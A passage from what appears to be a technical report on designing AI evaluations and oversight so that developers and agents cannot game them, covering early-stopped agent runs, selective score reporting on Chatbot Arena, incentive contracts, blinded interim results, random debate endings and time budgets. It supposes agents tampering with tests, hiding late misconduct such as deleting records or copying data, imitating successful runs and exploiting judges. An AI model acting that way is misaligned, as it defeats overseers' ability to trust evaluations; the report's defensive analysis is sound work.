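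The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, so a version that has memorised the answers could qualify without becoming more capable. An overseer therefore also needs to test versions on new tasks. In these experiments, final versions did improve on new tasks, scoring an average of 4.9 points higher than the originals on 500 new mathematics problems.

### Cutting off a single attempt

An evaluator can also save effort by stopping an attempt early, once the agent's success or failure seems clear. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, used more than 21,000 past agent runs to train one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure. The classifiers use the agent's actions, the text of the run and, where available, its overlap with a known solution. After each step, EarlyEval halts the run if either classifier's confidence is high enough, and it records the predicted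 outcome as the score.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on agents whose runs they had left out of the training data. These are the results at the confidence thresholds they recommend:

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Predicted successes that were right | Predicted failures that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 25.4% | 82.7% | 89.4% |
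| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffold | 17.7% | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | No successes predicted | 96.6% |

A scaffold is the software that connects an AI model to tools and determines how the model works through a task. Predictions of success were much less reliable for unfamiliar scaffolds because each scaffold arranges the steps of a run differently.

On SWE-bench Verified, the average agent's score changed by only 1.1 points, partly because opposite errors cancelled out. At the reported rates, about 102 of 500 tasks would be predicted successes and 72 would be predicted failures. About six of the predicted successes would have failed, and about two of the predicted failures would have succeeded. The net error is about four tasks, or 0.8 points.

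EarlyEval records a success if it halts a run after the agent reaches a correct solution but before the agent would have broken it. The opposite error, recording a failure when the agent would have gone on to succeed, matters more in a test for dangerous abilities, because these late successes may be what the overseer wants to find. On Toolathlon, about 3.4% of the runs that EarlyEval ended as failures would have succeeded.

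Stopping a run early makes late misconduct harder to detect, because the classifiers predict only whether the agent will solve the task. Shi and colleagues describe a run in which the agent made the correct repair at step 23 of 45, so a perfect predictor could have skipped about half the run. If the agent would have deleted records or copied private data at step 40, the prediction of success would still be right, but the evaluator would never see the misconduct. Stopping runs that are predicted to fail carries a similar risk, since a stuck agent may have the strongest reason to tamper with the tests.

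The agent's behaviour was the most important information for the classifiers' predictions. Without it, EarlyEval could halt only 23% of SWE-bench runs instead of 35%. An agent could learn to imitate the early steps of successful runs, although Shi and colleagues' experiments did not train agents against the classifiers.

Shi and colleagues intend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and advise running agents to completion for final scores. An evaluation of conduct should also let every attempt reach its natural end or its cap. If an evaluator uses early prediction, they should label the outcome as predicted in the record, so that nobody later mistakes it for an observed one.

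### Retesting in private and publishing the best score

A developer engages in optional stopping when it tests a system privately, sees the score and then decides whether to test again or publish. Even if each test has a fixed length and is analyzed correctly, the published score is biased if the developer can leave out the other scores.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published score is about 3 points too high. The bias grows slowly with the number of versions:

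| Versions tested | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

The effect on whether a system passes can be greater. If its true score is 67 and the pass mark is 70, the system passes a single test 6.7% of the time, but it passes at least one of ten tests 50% of the time. The bias is smaller when all versions face the same tasks, because their scores then share some of the same random error.

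*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which scores to disclose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example, to three. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

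The platform, now called Arena, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It also disputed the size of the effect, saying that a simulation that showed gains of more than 100 rating points used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. In Arena's own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank as new votes arrived.

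A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the standard error of the rating is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest rating among 50 equally good versions would then be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it would be about 25 points too high.

Arena also pointed out that chance could explain the difference between the ratings of two submissions of the same model, 1069 and 1054. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating exploits such chance differences. When the versions really differ, only part of the gain is luck, because choosing the best also finds a better model, as Arena argued.

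The platform has since changed its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 marked a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Developers who tested ten or fewer got no such label, although the best score among ten equally good versions would still be about 10 points too high after 3,000 votes each. Arena's policy of April 2026 removes this gap by marking as preliminary any score that uses pre-release votes, until enough new votes arrive. Once a public model's test begins, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the result.

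These rules don't meet Singh and colleagues' main demand. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. New votes remove the bias only if they replace the old ones. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, the combined score would keep about 60% of the original bias.

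New votes also cannot undo an advantage that a developer gained by training on data from earlier tests. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and a model as judge, so the result may not apply to human votes on new questions.

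An overseer can limit selective reporting by requiring the developer to register each official test before it starts and by publishing every result. The more attempts the overseer permits, the stricter each test must be. For example, if the overseer permits three attempts and limits the overall chance of false acceptance to 5%, each attempt can have a false acceptance rate of about 1.7%. The overseer could also charge for each attempt, as discussed in the next section.

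Registration can't reveal tests that a developer runs on its own computers. The official test should therefore use new tasks, and the developer should name one version before seeing them. Private testing can then help the developer find a better version, but luck in the private scores won't carry over to the official score.

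## Making strategic stopping unprofitable

A developer that must pay for each official test has a financial reason not to submit an unfit system. The strength of that reason depends on the fee, the value of approval and the probability that an unfit system passes. A stopping rule affects only that probability, so an overseer can't tell from the rule alone whether developers will submit unfit systems.

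### The participant's calculation

Let C be the cost of entering the process and V the value of approval to the participant. A participant that wants to maximize its expected profit enters if:

probability of approval > C/V

With C = 1 and V = 10, a null participant enters if its chance of approval is above 10%. Ten uncorrected 5% checks give it a chance of about 17% if they are one-sided, compared with 19% in Pocock's two-sided figures. An anytime-valid 5% rule gives it at most 5%. The expected profit is V times the chance of approval, minus C:

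| Rule | Null participant's chance of approval | Expected profit if V = 10 | Expected profit if V = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten uncorrected one-sided 5% checks | about 17% | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Anytime-valid 5% rule | up to 5% | −0.5 at best | 0.5 at best |
| Anytime-valid 3.3% rule | up to 3.3% | −0.67 at best | 0 at best |

The 5% rule is equally valid in both columns, but at V = 30 it can still attract null participants. To deter them in the betting game described earlier, the overseer would have to wait until the money reached $30 instead of $20. In general, the evidence has to reach V/C.

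The condition comes from *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), which models drug approval. A regulator can screen out every company that knows its drug is worse than the existing treatment by setting the test's error rate to the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) puts this ratio at $119.2 million/$802 million, or 14.9%, for an average final-stage trial. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the ratio to 2.7%. A conventional 5% level would therefore be stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lenient for the most profitable ones.

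An overseer who finds that entry is profitable for null participants can raise the fee, reduce what approval is worth or demand more evidence. Demanding more evidence is often the easiest of these, because winnings in the betting game multiply. If approval is worth 1,000 times the fee, the money in the game has to reach $1,000. The agent from the earlier example, which passes 70% of tasks against a bar of 50%, would need about 84 tasks to reach that amount, compared with about 36 to reach $20.

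### Rewards that depend on the strength of the evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers replacing all-or-nothing approval with contracts that give larger rewards for stronger evidence, such as a licence to make more profit. It begins with an ordinary test that approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones after a $10 million trial. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

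To prevent this, the average reward for a null participant must not exceed the fee, which means the reward divided by the fee must be an e-value. Bates and colleagues prove that only these contracts give the overseer the best worst-case result when the share of null participants is unknown. Under any other contract, some null participants profit from entering, and the overseer loses if nearly all applicants are null participants of this kind.

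The result doesn't require the overseer to know how much risk participants will tolerate. A risk-averse participant values an uncertain reward at less than its average, so null participants that are risk-averse also stay out. Some good participants may stay out for the same reason.

### When the participant can choose the stopping time

A contract for a single dataset leaves a participant no chance to stop at a favourable moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend it to a process without a fixed length:

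1. The overseer announces an entry fee, a choice of reward schemes and the payment schedule. The overseer can also commit to a rule for ending the process.
2. A participant that wants to enter pays the fee and chooses a scheme.
3. Before each round, the participant sets its bet if the scheme has one. The round produces a result, and the overseer recalculates the total reward.
4. If the overseer's rule does not end the process, the participant decides whether to stop or continue.

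With deferred rewards, the participant receives a single reward at the end, based on the evidence at that time. Before then, the potential reward can rise or fall. With incremental rewards, the participant receives each increase immediately and keeps it, so the total must never fall. Deferred rewards suit a single decision to approve a system, while incremental rewards suit a release that expands in stages.

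Chugg and colleagues call a contract null-deterring if no null participant can expect more than the fee, whatever it bets and whenever it stops. They prove that a contract with deferred rewards is null-deterring exactly when the reward divided by the fee is an e-process for every scheme on offer, taking the overseer's ending rule into account. This follows because the condition for deterrence is the definition of an e-process multiplied by the fee. If the ratio is not an e-process, some null participant has a stopping strategy with an expected profit.

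With the earlier record of a promising agent and a fee of 1, the developer could stop after ten tasks and take a deferred reward of 5.31, or continue and take 20.41 after fourteen. But the agent could also have failed repeatedly after the tenth task, and the developer would have lost most of the reward. Because the developer bears that risk, the overseer can let it choose when to stop.

When rewards are incremental, their expected total over the whole process must not exceed the fee. A participant has no reason to leave early, since it pays nothing for further rounds and can't lose the rewards it has already received.

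### Payments at milestones

An overseer who pays in increments can't simply pay for the highest evidence level reached so far. Suppose the fee is 1 and the participant receives 2 when the evidence reaches 2, another 2 when it reaches 4, and another 4 when it reaches 8. A null agent that passes exactly half its tasks can bet everything on passing each one. It reaches the three levels with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so its expected payment is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is twice the fee.

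The solution is to treat the fee as a budget. By Ville's inequality, a null participant reaches evidence level a with probability at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level costs at most r/a on average. These costs must add up to no more than the fee. In one scheme that Chugg and colleagues test, 80% of the budget goes to the first milestone:

| Evidence level | Payment | Null participant's chance of reaching it | Expected payment to a null participant |
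|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | up to 1/2 | up to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | up to 1/4 | up to 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | up to 1/8 | up to 0.1 |
| All three | 2.8 | | up to 1.0 |

The null agent that bets everything on each pass now receives exactly 1 on average, so it makes no profit after the fee of 1. A good agent that bets sensibly and continues long enough will reach all three levels and receive 2.8 for the same fee.

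A second scheme gives 80% of the budget to the last milestone, with payments of 0.2, 0.4 and 6.4. A good participant can earn 7 in total, while a null participant still expects at most 1. The overseer also withholds most of the reward until the evidence is stronger.

That difference matters for safety because a scheme that deters null participants from entering can still have a high false acceptance rate among those that do enter. Under the first scheme, up to half of the null participants that enter receive 1.6 and make a profit. If the first payment were permission to release a system to some users, up to half of the unfit systems that entered would reach those users. An overseer should therefore attach only harmless rewards to low evidence levels, and choose the level required for any risky permission based on the false acceptance rate it can tolerate.

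### When a good participant stops

With deferred rewards, a good participant weighs the growth of the evidence against the cost of waiting. Chugg and colleagues assume that it values the logarithm of its reward and discounts that value by a fixed proportion each round. For a fixed way of betting, its best strategy is then to stop once the reward reaches a threshold. An approximate rule for that threshold is:

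log of the reward = average growth of the log evidence per round / discount rate

The agent with a 70% pass rate gains about 0.082 per task if it bets on 70%. It stops at about 15 times the fee if each further task reduces the reward's value by 3%, but at only about twice the fee if the reduction is 10%. The approximation becomes less accurate as participants become less patient, but it shows why an overseer can't assume that a good developer will continue until the evidence is strong. If the overseer needs a certain level of evidence, the contract should pay nothing below it.

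Impatience also changes how a participant bets. In a simulation of the second milestone scheme with 10% discounting, the bet with the fastest long-run growth earned 63% of the best possible value. The best fixed bet was larger, roughly equivalent to betting as if the agent's pass rate were 84% when its true rate was 70%. These choices affect the good participant's profit but not the limit on what a null participant can expect.

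### Free and hidden attempts

All of these contracts rely on participants having to pay another fee if they abandon a bad record and start again. As Tetenov points out, if one attempt loses money on average and each new attempt costs the same, making many attempts and choosing the best result also loses money. If extra attempts are free, the participant can keep trying until one succeeds.

*Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (Michaillat and McCloskey, 2022) calculates how strong the evidence must be when a researcher collects one new sample after another, tests each separately and reports the best result. The researcher stops at the first significant result or when an outside event, such as a loss of funding, ends the project. The calculation accounts for how a stricter test makes a false positive less likely on each attempt but also leads the researcher to make more attempts.

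The critical value is how large a test result must be to count as significant, measured here in standard errors. For a one-sided 5% test, Michaillat and McCloskey raise it from 1.65 to 2.31, about the value for an ordinary test at one fifth of that significance level, or 1%. The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2024), gives the same one-fifth rule for a model based on medical research.

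The one-fifth rule fits a researcher with about an 80% chance of finishing each attempt before the project ends. Their formulas show what happens when attempts become easier:

| Chance of finishing each attempt | False positive rate at 1.65 | Critical value that restores 5% | Average attempts at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.95 | 2 |
| 80% | 21% | 2.31 | 5 |
| 99% | 84% | 3.28 | 95 |
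| 99.9% | 98% | 3.88 | 950 |

The required value grows without limit as the chance approaches 100%, so 2.31 is a poor default for AI evaluations, where a developer can run a model hundreds of times in a day. The overseer would also have to know how many attempts the developer can make, which is usually harder than charging for each official attempt.

*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, reaches a similar conclusion about research that tests many hypotheses. The tests need a correction if the cost of the research doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, but not if the cost rises in proportion to that number.

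### Standards that are too strict

Once a rule keeps all null participants out, making it stricter adds no protection. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies participants that know how good their product is and choose both whether to enter and how much data to pay for. At any significance level, participants enter only if their product's quality is above some cut-off. At one critical level, this cut-off equals the quality the overseer requires. A more lenient level admits some bad products, while a stricter one only discourages some good ones, because the bad ones were already staying out.

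With C = 1 and V = 10, for example, a system slightly above the bar might have an 8% chance of passing a 5% test, so its developer would expect to lose money and wouldn't enter. The developer would enter a 10% test if the system's chance of passing rose above 10%, while a null participant could still expect at best to break even.

An overseer who looks only at the applicants can miss this problem. Hossain and colleagues show that relaxing the standard can increase the share of good applicants that fail, because systems only slightly above the bar start to apply. The overseer might conclude that the new standard was worse for good developers, even though more of them were gaining approval.

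Full deterrence is a cautious choice. Tetenov shows that an overseer with a reliable prior over possible proposals should accept somewhat weaker evidence. Some slightly harmful proposals then get through, but good ones pass more often. As bad proposals come to make up most of the pool, the best standard approaches the fully deterrent one. If a false acceptance could cause severe harm, the overseer has little reason to accept weaker evidence.

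### Conditions that an overseer can arrange

Rerunning an AI model usually costs too little to deter anyone. If approval is worth 10 and each attempt costs 0.01, a null participant enters unless its chance of approval is below 0.1%. Under a 5% rule, it could need as few as 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of 0.2. The overseer should therefore charge a fee for each official start, whatever the computing cost. The fee could be money, a deposit or one of a limited number of submissions, as long as the developer values it. The overseer can refund the fee after success, but the calculation must then count the refund as part of V.

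A model in training receives rewards but pays no fee, and it usually can't decline to take part. The overseer can build both a fee and the option to decline into the reward. Suppose a model scores 0 for abstaining, −1 for a claim the judge rejects and 9 for one it accepts. This is equivalent to a fee of 1 per claim and a reward of 10 for approval. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong claims, a wrong claim scores −0.5 on average, so abstaining is better. If repeated checks raise that rate to 17%, a wrong claim scores 0.7 on average, and training would reward the model for making it. None of the works on these contracts tests this with a model in training. The 5% rate would also have to hold after training, when the model might have learned which arguments the judge overrates.

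Participants often don't know whether they are null. Suppose a developer thinks its system has only a 10% chance of being fit, and the overseer uses the milestone scheme that pays a good participant 2.8. The developer's expected payment could be as high as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.18, so entering is worthwhile even though the system is probably unfit. Reducing every payment by 20% would lower this to about 0.94 and make entry unprofitable. The smaller payments would also discourage some developers of good systems.

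The overseer must also make sure that the tested system is the one people will use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined the contracts and documentation of six AI providers. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. Four providers offered named, fixed versions, but even these can behave differently if the provider changes how it runs the model. An overseer would need a contract that names the version, requires notice of changes and makes continued approval depend on a new test.

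### Payments when a client can leave at any time

A provider could also switch to a cheaper model after approval without telling its client. Paying for good results seems to solve this, but the client's freedom to leave can undermine the incentive. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show how two common forms of payment fail:

- If the client pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. In data from an agent leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.4 times as much. Reaching the first success would therefore cost the provider about 2.8 times as much with Opus.
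- If the client pays only when every task succeeds and leaves after the first failure, the provider never receives anything. It therefore has no reason to pay for the better model.

The proposed solution is to pay the provider a fixed amount at the end if the record is at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one. In the leaderboard data, Opus succeeded on 61% of tasks and Sonnet on 50%. If the client leaves at the first failure, the provider earns the payment only if at least two successes came before it, which happens 37% of the time with Opus and 25% with Sonnet.

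The payment must then be large enough for this 12-point difference to cover the extra cost of Opus. For this exit rule alone, that is about 16 times the cost of one task with Opus. A contract that works for every way the client might leave must pay at least as much. Even an honest provider would receive nothing 63% of the time in this example. Velasevic and colleagues can limit that risk by accepting weaker records, but the payment must then be larger.

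The contract is designed against one cheaper model and may not deter others. In simulations, a contract that deterred one model sometimes failed to deter another that was both less accurate and more expensive. In the leaderboard data, however, a contract designed against one Claude model deterred every other Claude model listed. The method also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

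### Conditions that an overseer cannot arrange

Testing a single named version on new tasks, as recommended earlier, keeps lucky private attempts from affecting an official evaluation. Debates and critique loops have no equivalent remedy for arguments drafted in private.

When evidence is selected, the reward is also no longer tied to the e-process. In the earlier example, where a participant privately holds 20 items of evidence, a wrong answer reached odds of 19 to 1 with probability 58% instead of 3.9%. If approval is worth 10, a participant with a wrong answer would pay any fee below 5.8. A fee of 6 would deter it, while a participant with a right answer would still enter because it succeeds 98% of the time. With 30 items, however, a wrong answer succeeds 96% of the time and a right one almost always. Only a fee between about 9.6 and 10 would then deter participants with wrong answers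 but not those with right ones, and the overseer would have to know the number of items to set it.

The overseer also usually doesn't know how much a developer values approval. A developer competing to release a model first may value it far more than the overseer estimates, and the required evidence rises with that value. The overseer can use a high estimate, at the risk of discouraging developers with less to gain. If an AI agent's goals differ from its training reward, the overseer may have no meaningful estimate of how much the agent values approval. If passing an evaluation helps the agent achieve something that the reward doesn't measure, a penalty in that reward may barely influence its decision. The overseer then has to rely on limiting what the agent can see and control.

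## Controlling who sees interim results and when the end can fall

An overseer who can't remove the incentive to manipulate when a process ends can still make manipulation harder by limiting what participants know about interim results and how much they can influence the ending. Drug regulators, auction sites, stock exchanges and blockchain networks have all used such protections. Each has drawbacks, and the case for using them in AI oversight is mostly inferred from these other fields.

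### Hiding the running score

In most large clinical trials, the sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, doesn't see the results until the trial ends. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the latest international guidance on trials that can stop early or change course. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, wrote it, and the FDA, the US regulator, published it as a non-binding draft. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports only one final text from the ICH's June 2026 assembly, an annex on good clinical practice, so E20 was apparently still a draft then.

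Under the FDA draft, the sponsor, the doctors running the trial and the patients should not see interim results for each treatment group, even if the groups are labelled only A and B. Doctors who know these results might recruit other kinds of patients or assess outcomes differently, and patients who hear of a weak early result might drop out. The draft describes such changes in behaviour as difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for. That is a good reason to prevent them, but it also makes it hard to measure how much harm is avoided by withholding these results.

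A separate group of statisticians prepares the interim results, and an independent committee reviews them. Ideally, nobody else has access. The committee then sends its recommendation to designated staff at the sponsor who don't work on the trial. If it recommends stopping early, it may also send the main results, so that the sponsor can decide. Otherwise, the sponsor should be able to carry out the recommendation without seeing any interim results. A sponsor who wants more access has to justify it in advance and keep a detailed record of who saw what.

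A decision based on an interim score can reveal the score, even if the score itself is kept secret. Suppose an evaluator of an AI agent looks at the results partway through, then sets the total number of tasks so that the final standard error will be 2.5 percentage points. If the developer learns that the total is 336, it can calculate that the interim score was about 70% or about 30%. The ICH's remedy is to allow only a few totals. If the evaluator must choose between 200 and 400 tasks, a total of 400 reveals only that the score was between about 15% and 85%.

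When a participant controls the timing, hiding the score can make it much less likely that an unfit agent is accepted. In the earlier 100-task evaluation, a developer who watches the results and stops at the first significant batch gets an unfit agent accepted 10.3% of the time. A developer who has to choose the batch without seeing any results can't take advantage of a lucky run, so the rate stays below 5%, as in a single test. This protection requires hiding the agent's logs too if the developer could tell from them which tasks the agent passed.

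Debates are harder to blind than drug trials because debaters can read the whole transcript, whereas a drug company can't calculate the interim result without knowing which patients received the drug. A debater with access to a model similar to the judge could run it on the transcript after every turn to estimate the judge's confidence. The overseer can make this estimate less accurate by keeping the judge's identity secret or drawing the judge at random from several models, but a persuasive argument will probably affect all the models similarly.

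Blinding also removes useful feedback. In the short-story debates described earlier, debaters could see the judge's probabilities, so an honest debater could have noticed that the judge had misunderstood something. The overseer could let the judge ask questions but not state a probability, although debaters would still get hints from the questions. Independent review takes staff and paperwork. Drug companies already complain that justifying an adaptive trial design seems to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

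### Extending the deadline after a late move

A fixed deadline rewards anyone who acts too late for others to respond. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, measured this on two auction sites whose rules were similar except for the ending. An eBay auction closed at a set time, while an Amazon auction continued past its scheduled end until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On both sites, a bidder could enter a maximum price early, and the software would then bid just enough to stay ahead. eBay advised its users to do this, but many waited:

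| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions studied | 240 | 240 |
| Computer auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the last minute | 89 | 1 |
| Auctions with a bid in the last ten seconds | 29 | 0 |

The Amazon figures count back from the time at which the auction would have closed without the late bid.

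A last-second bid can defeat rivals who raise their offers only when someone outbids them. It also helps experts on antiques, who would reveal that an item is valuable by bidding early. People seem to learn the tactic, since more experienced bidders bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon. In a survey of late eBay bidders with a 20% response rate, 91% said they had planned from early on to bid late. Of the respondents, 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived after the auction closed, but most of them continued to bid late.

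The buyers and sellers on the two sites might have differed in other ways, so Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) ran controlled experiments in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*. They found that the ending rule was enough to produce the difference. The effect may depend on details, since preliminary studies found a less clear effect on late bidding on Yahoo!, where sellers could choose a fixed close or a five-minute extension. Roth and Ockenfels don't conclude that sellers should always prefer extensions, because experts may favour auctions where they can hide what they know.

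The right of reply in the earlier debate rule is an extension of this kind. The auction evidence suggests that such extensions may seldom be needed once participants expect them, since only 28 of the 240 Amazon auctions ran past their scheduled end. But a bidder who extends an auction may have to pay the price offered, while a debater loses almost nothing by making another claim. If every new claim extended the debate, a debater who was behind could keep it going indefinitely. To prevent this, the overseer can limit the number of extensions and grant one only when a late claim has substantially changed the judge's confidence. The last extension then has a fixed deadline, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

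### Endings that nobody can predict

A random ending protects only against people who can't predict it. In the candle auctions of seventeenth-century England, the last bid before a candle went out won. Waiting to bid was risky because nobody could be sure when the flame would die. But in 1662 the diarist Samuel Pepys recorded that one successful bidder had noticed that the smoke sank just before the candle went out, and used this to time his bids.

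Some stock exchanges use random endings to discourage traders from moving the closing price with a last-second order. The London Stock Exchange ends its closing auction at a random moment within a 30-second window. Hong Kong's exchange suspended its closing auction in 2009 after HSBC's shares fell by about 12% in one session. It brought the auction back in 2016 with a random close and limits on price changes. Because it introduced both protections together, calmer trading afterwards would not show that the random close was responsible.

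Suppose the overseer of a debate sets a minimum of 4 rounds, and from the fourth round on, each round has a 0.25 probability of being the last. The first three rounds always take place, and the expected number of rounds from the fourth on is 1/0.25 = 4, so the expected length is 3 + 4 = 7 rounds.

| Round | Probability that it is the last | Probability that the debate ends before it |
|---|---|---|
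| 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 19% | 25% |
| 6 | 14% | 44% |
| 7 | 11% | 58% |
| 8 | 8% | 68% |
| 10 | 4% | 82% |

In a debate fixed at seven rounds, a debater can save a misleading claim for the seventh, knowing that no round will follow. With the random ending, that plan works only 11% of the time, and 58% of debates end before the seventh round. The best round for the claim is the fourth, but even then the opponent gets another round to answer it 75% of the time.

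If a debater wins 90% of the time when the claim goes unanswered and 20% when it is answered, a debater who saves it for the end of the fixed-length debate has a 90% chance of winning. A debater who uses it in the fourth round of the random-length debate has a chance of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20%, or 37.5%. Waiting until the seventh round would lower this to about 16%, assuming that a debater who never uses the claim loses.

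A random ending makes the length of debates uneven. A quarter end at the minimum, perhaps before an honest debater has finished a complicated proof, and 13% last more than ten rounds. A cap of 12 rounds would reduce the expected length to 6.7, but in the 10% of debates that reached the twelfth round, the debaters would know it was the last.

The overseer could instead make every round from the fourth to the tenth equally likely to be the last. The expected length is still seven rounds, but at the start no round has more than about a 14% chance of being the last. But the debaters can rule out earlier rounds as the debate continues, so if it reaches the ninth round, they know there is a 50% chance that it is the last.

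A variant of the candle auction removes this weakness. The blockchain network Polkadot has run auctions in which bidding lasted for a fixed period, and the network then randomly chose an earlier moment as the official close. An overseer could likewise run all ten rounds, record the judge's confidence after each, and only then draw the round that counts. This takes three more rounds on average, but nobody can learn anything about the ending from seeing that the debate is still going.

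A random ending makes a last-minute surprise harder to plan, but a debater who can invent a new misleading claim every round will still have one left unanswered wherever the debate stops. An honest debater can also lose the chance to reply through bad luck. The overseer should therefore keep the earlier rule's final reply, in which the debater may answer the last claims but not add evidence. The overseer should also draw the ending from a public source of random numbers named beforehand, because an overseer who draws privately could keep redrawing until the debate ends at a convenient point.

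### A time budget for each side

Blockchain networks face a form of delay that resembles stalling in a debate. Some of them process transactions away from the main chain and let anyone challenge a result that looks false. Repeating the whole computation on the main chain would be too expensive, so the two sides play a dispute game:

1. One side states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the computation.
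2. The other side agrees or disagrees, which shows which half contains the first point of disagreement.
3. They repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.
4. The main chain carries out that step and declares the winner.

For a computation of a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds of halving. If each side has one day for every move, a dishonest side can cause 40 days of delay by using the full day each time. A chess clock prevents this by giving each side a fixed total time for all its moves. The system the network Optimism introduced in 2024 gave each side 3.5 days, and a side whose time ran out could no longer defend its position. A dishonest side could therefore add only about 3.5 days of delay, however many moves the game had, and the whole dispute could last about seven days.

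That bound applies to one dispute. An attacker who could start ten disputes, one after another, could cause 35 days of delay. Running the disputes at the same time restores the limit. Arbitrum, another such network, moved to a protocol that settles all rival claims about a result together, because its older protocol let an attacker prolong the delay by giving up one deposit after another. In AI oversight, an overseer would similarly need to attach the budget to the question or the developer, so that nobody gets a new budget by restarting the process.

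The time budget also has to give the honest side long enough to respond. Software can make each move quickly, but Optimism's clocks run for days, partly because an attacker might temporarily block the honest side's messages. A shorter clock would reduce the maximum delay but could let a false result stand.

A debate could give each side a total budget of words and computing time. This would be less effective than in a dispute game, where every move requires about the same resources, because a false claim in a debate can be much shorter than its refutation. With 600 words each, a dishonest debater could make 30 claims of 20 words, while an opponent who needed 60 words per refutation could answer only ten. The overseer could limit the number of claims as well as the number of words, or have the judge treat one clear refutation as evidence against the rest of that debater's claims.

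Debates and dispute games also differ in what happens when a budget runs out. In a dispute game, the side that runs out of time loses unless the other side also runs out of time. If a debater with no words left merely falls silent, the opponent can save its own words until then and speak unanswered. Reserving part of each budget for the final reply, for example 100 of the 600 words, would reduce this problem. Limits on delay in dispute games guarantee a correct result only because a machine can check the last step. A time budget ensures that a debate ends, but the judge can still be wrong.

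### Committing to the rule, the cap and the default

The FDA draft requires the sponsor to specify, before a trial starts, the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical methods, the expected rule for each decision and the measures that protect the trial's integrity. Otherwise, the sponsor could choose a rule to suit the results, and nobody could calculate the error rate.

Publishing the stopping rule lets participants aim at it, as an author model can aim at a critic's passing score, but keeping it secret lets the overseer manipulate the ending. In the 100-task evaluation, an overseer who could present any of the five batches as the planned end could accept unfit agents as often as a developer who watches the results. Participants may also work out a secret rule from past endings, while outsiders, who have seen fewer endings, still can't check it.

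Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and keep only the key secret. An overseer can follow the same principle by publishing the rule but hiding the particular tasks, scores and random draws:

| Item | When participants learn it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rule, minimum length, cap and default | Before the start | The overseer can't change them to suit the result |
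| Probabilities for a random ending | Before the start | Participants can check later that the draw followed them |
| The ending drawn | When it takes effect | Nobody can plan for it |
| Running score | After the result | Nobody can time an ending to it |
| Test tasks | After the result, or never if the overseer will reuse them | Nobody can prepare answers |
| Log of attempts and of who saw the scores | After the result | Outsiders can look for missing attempts |

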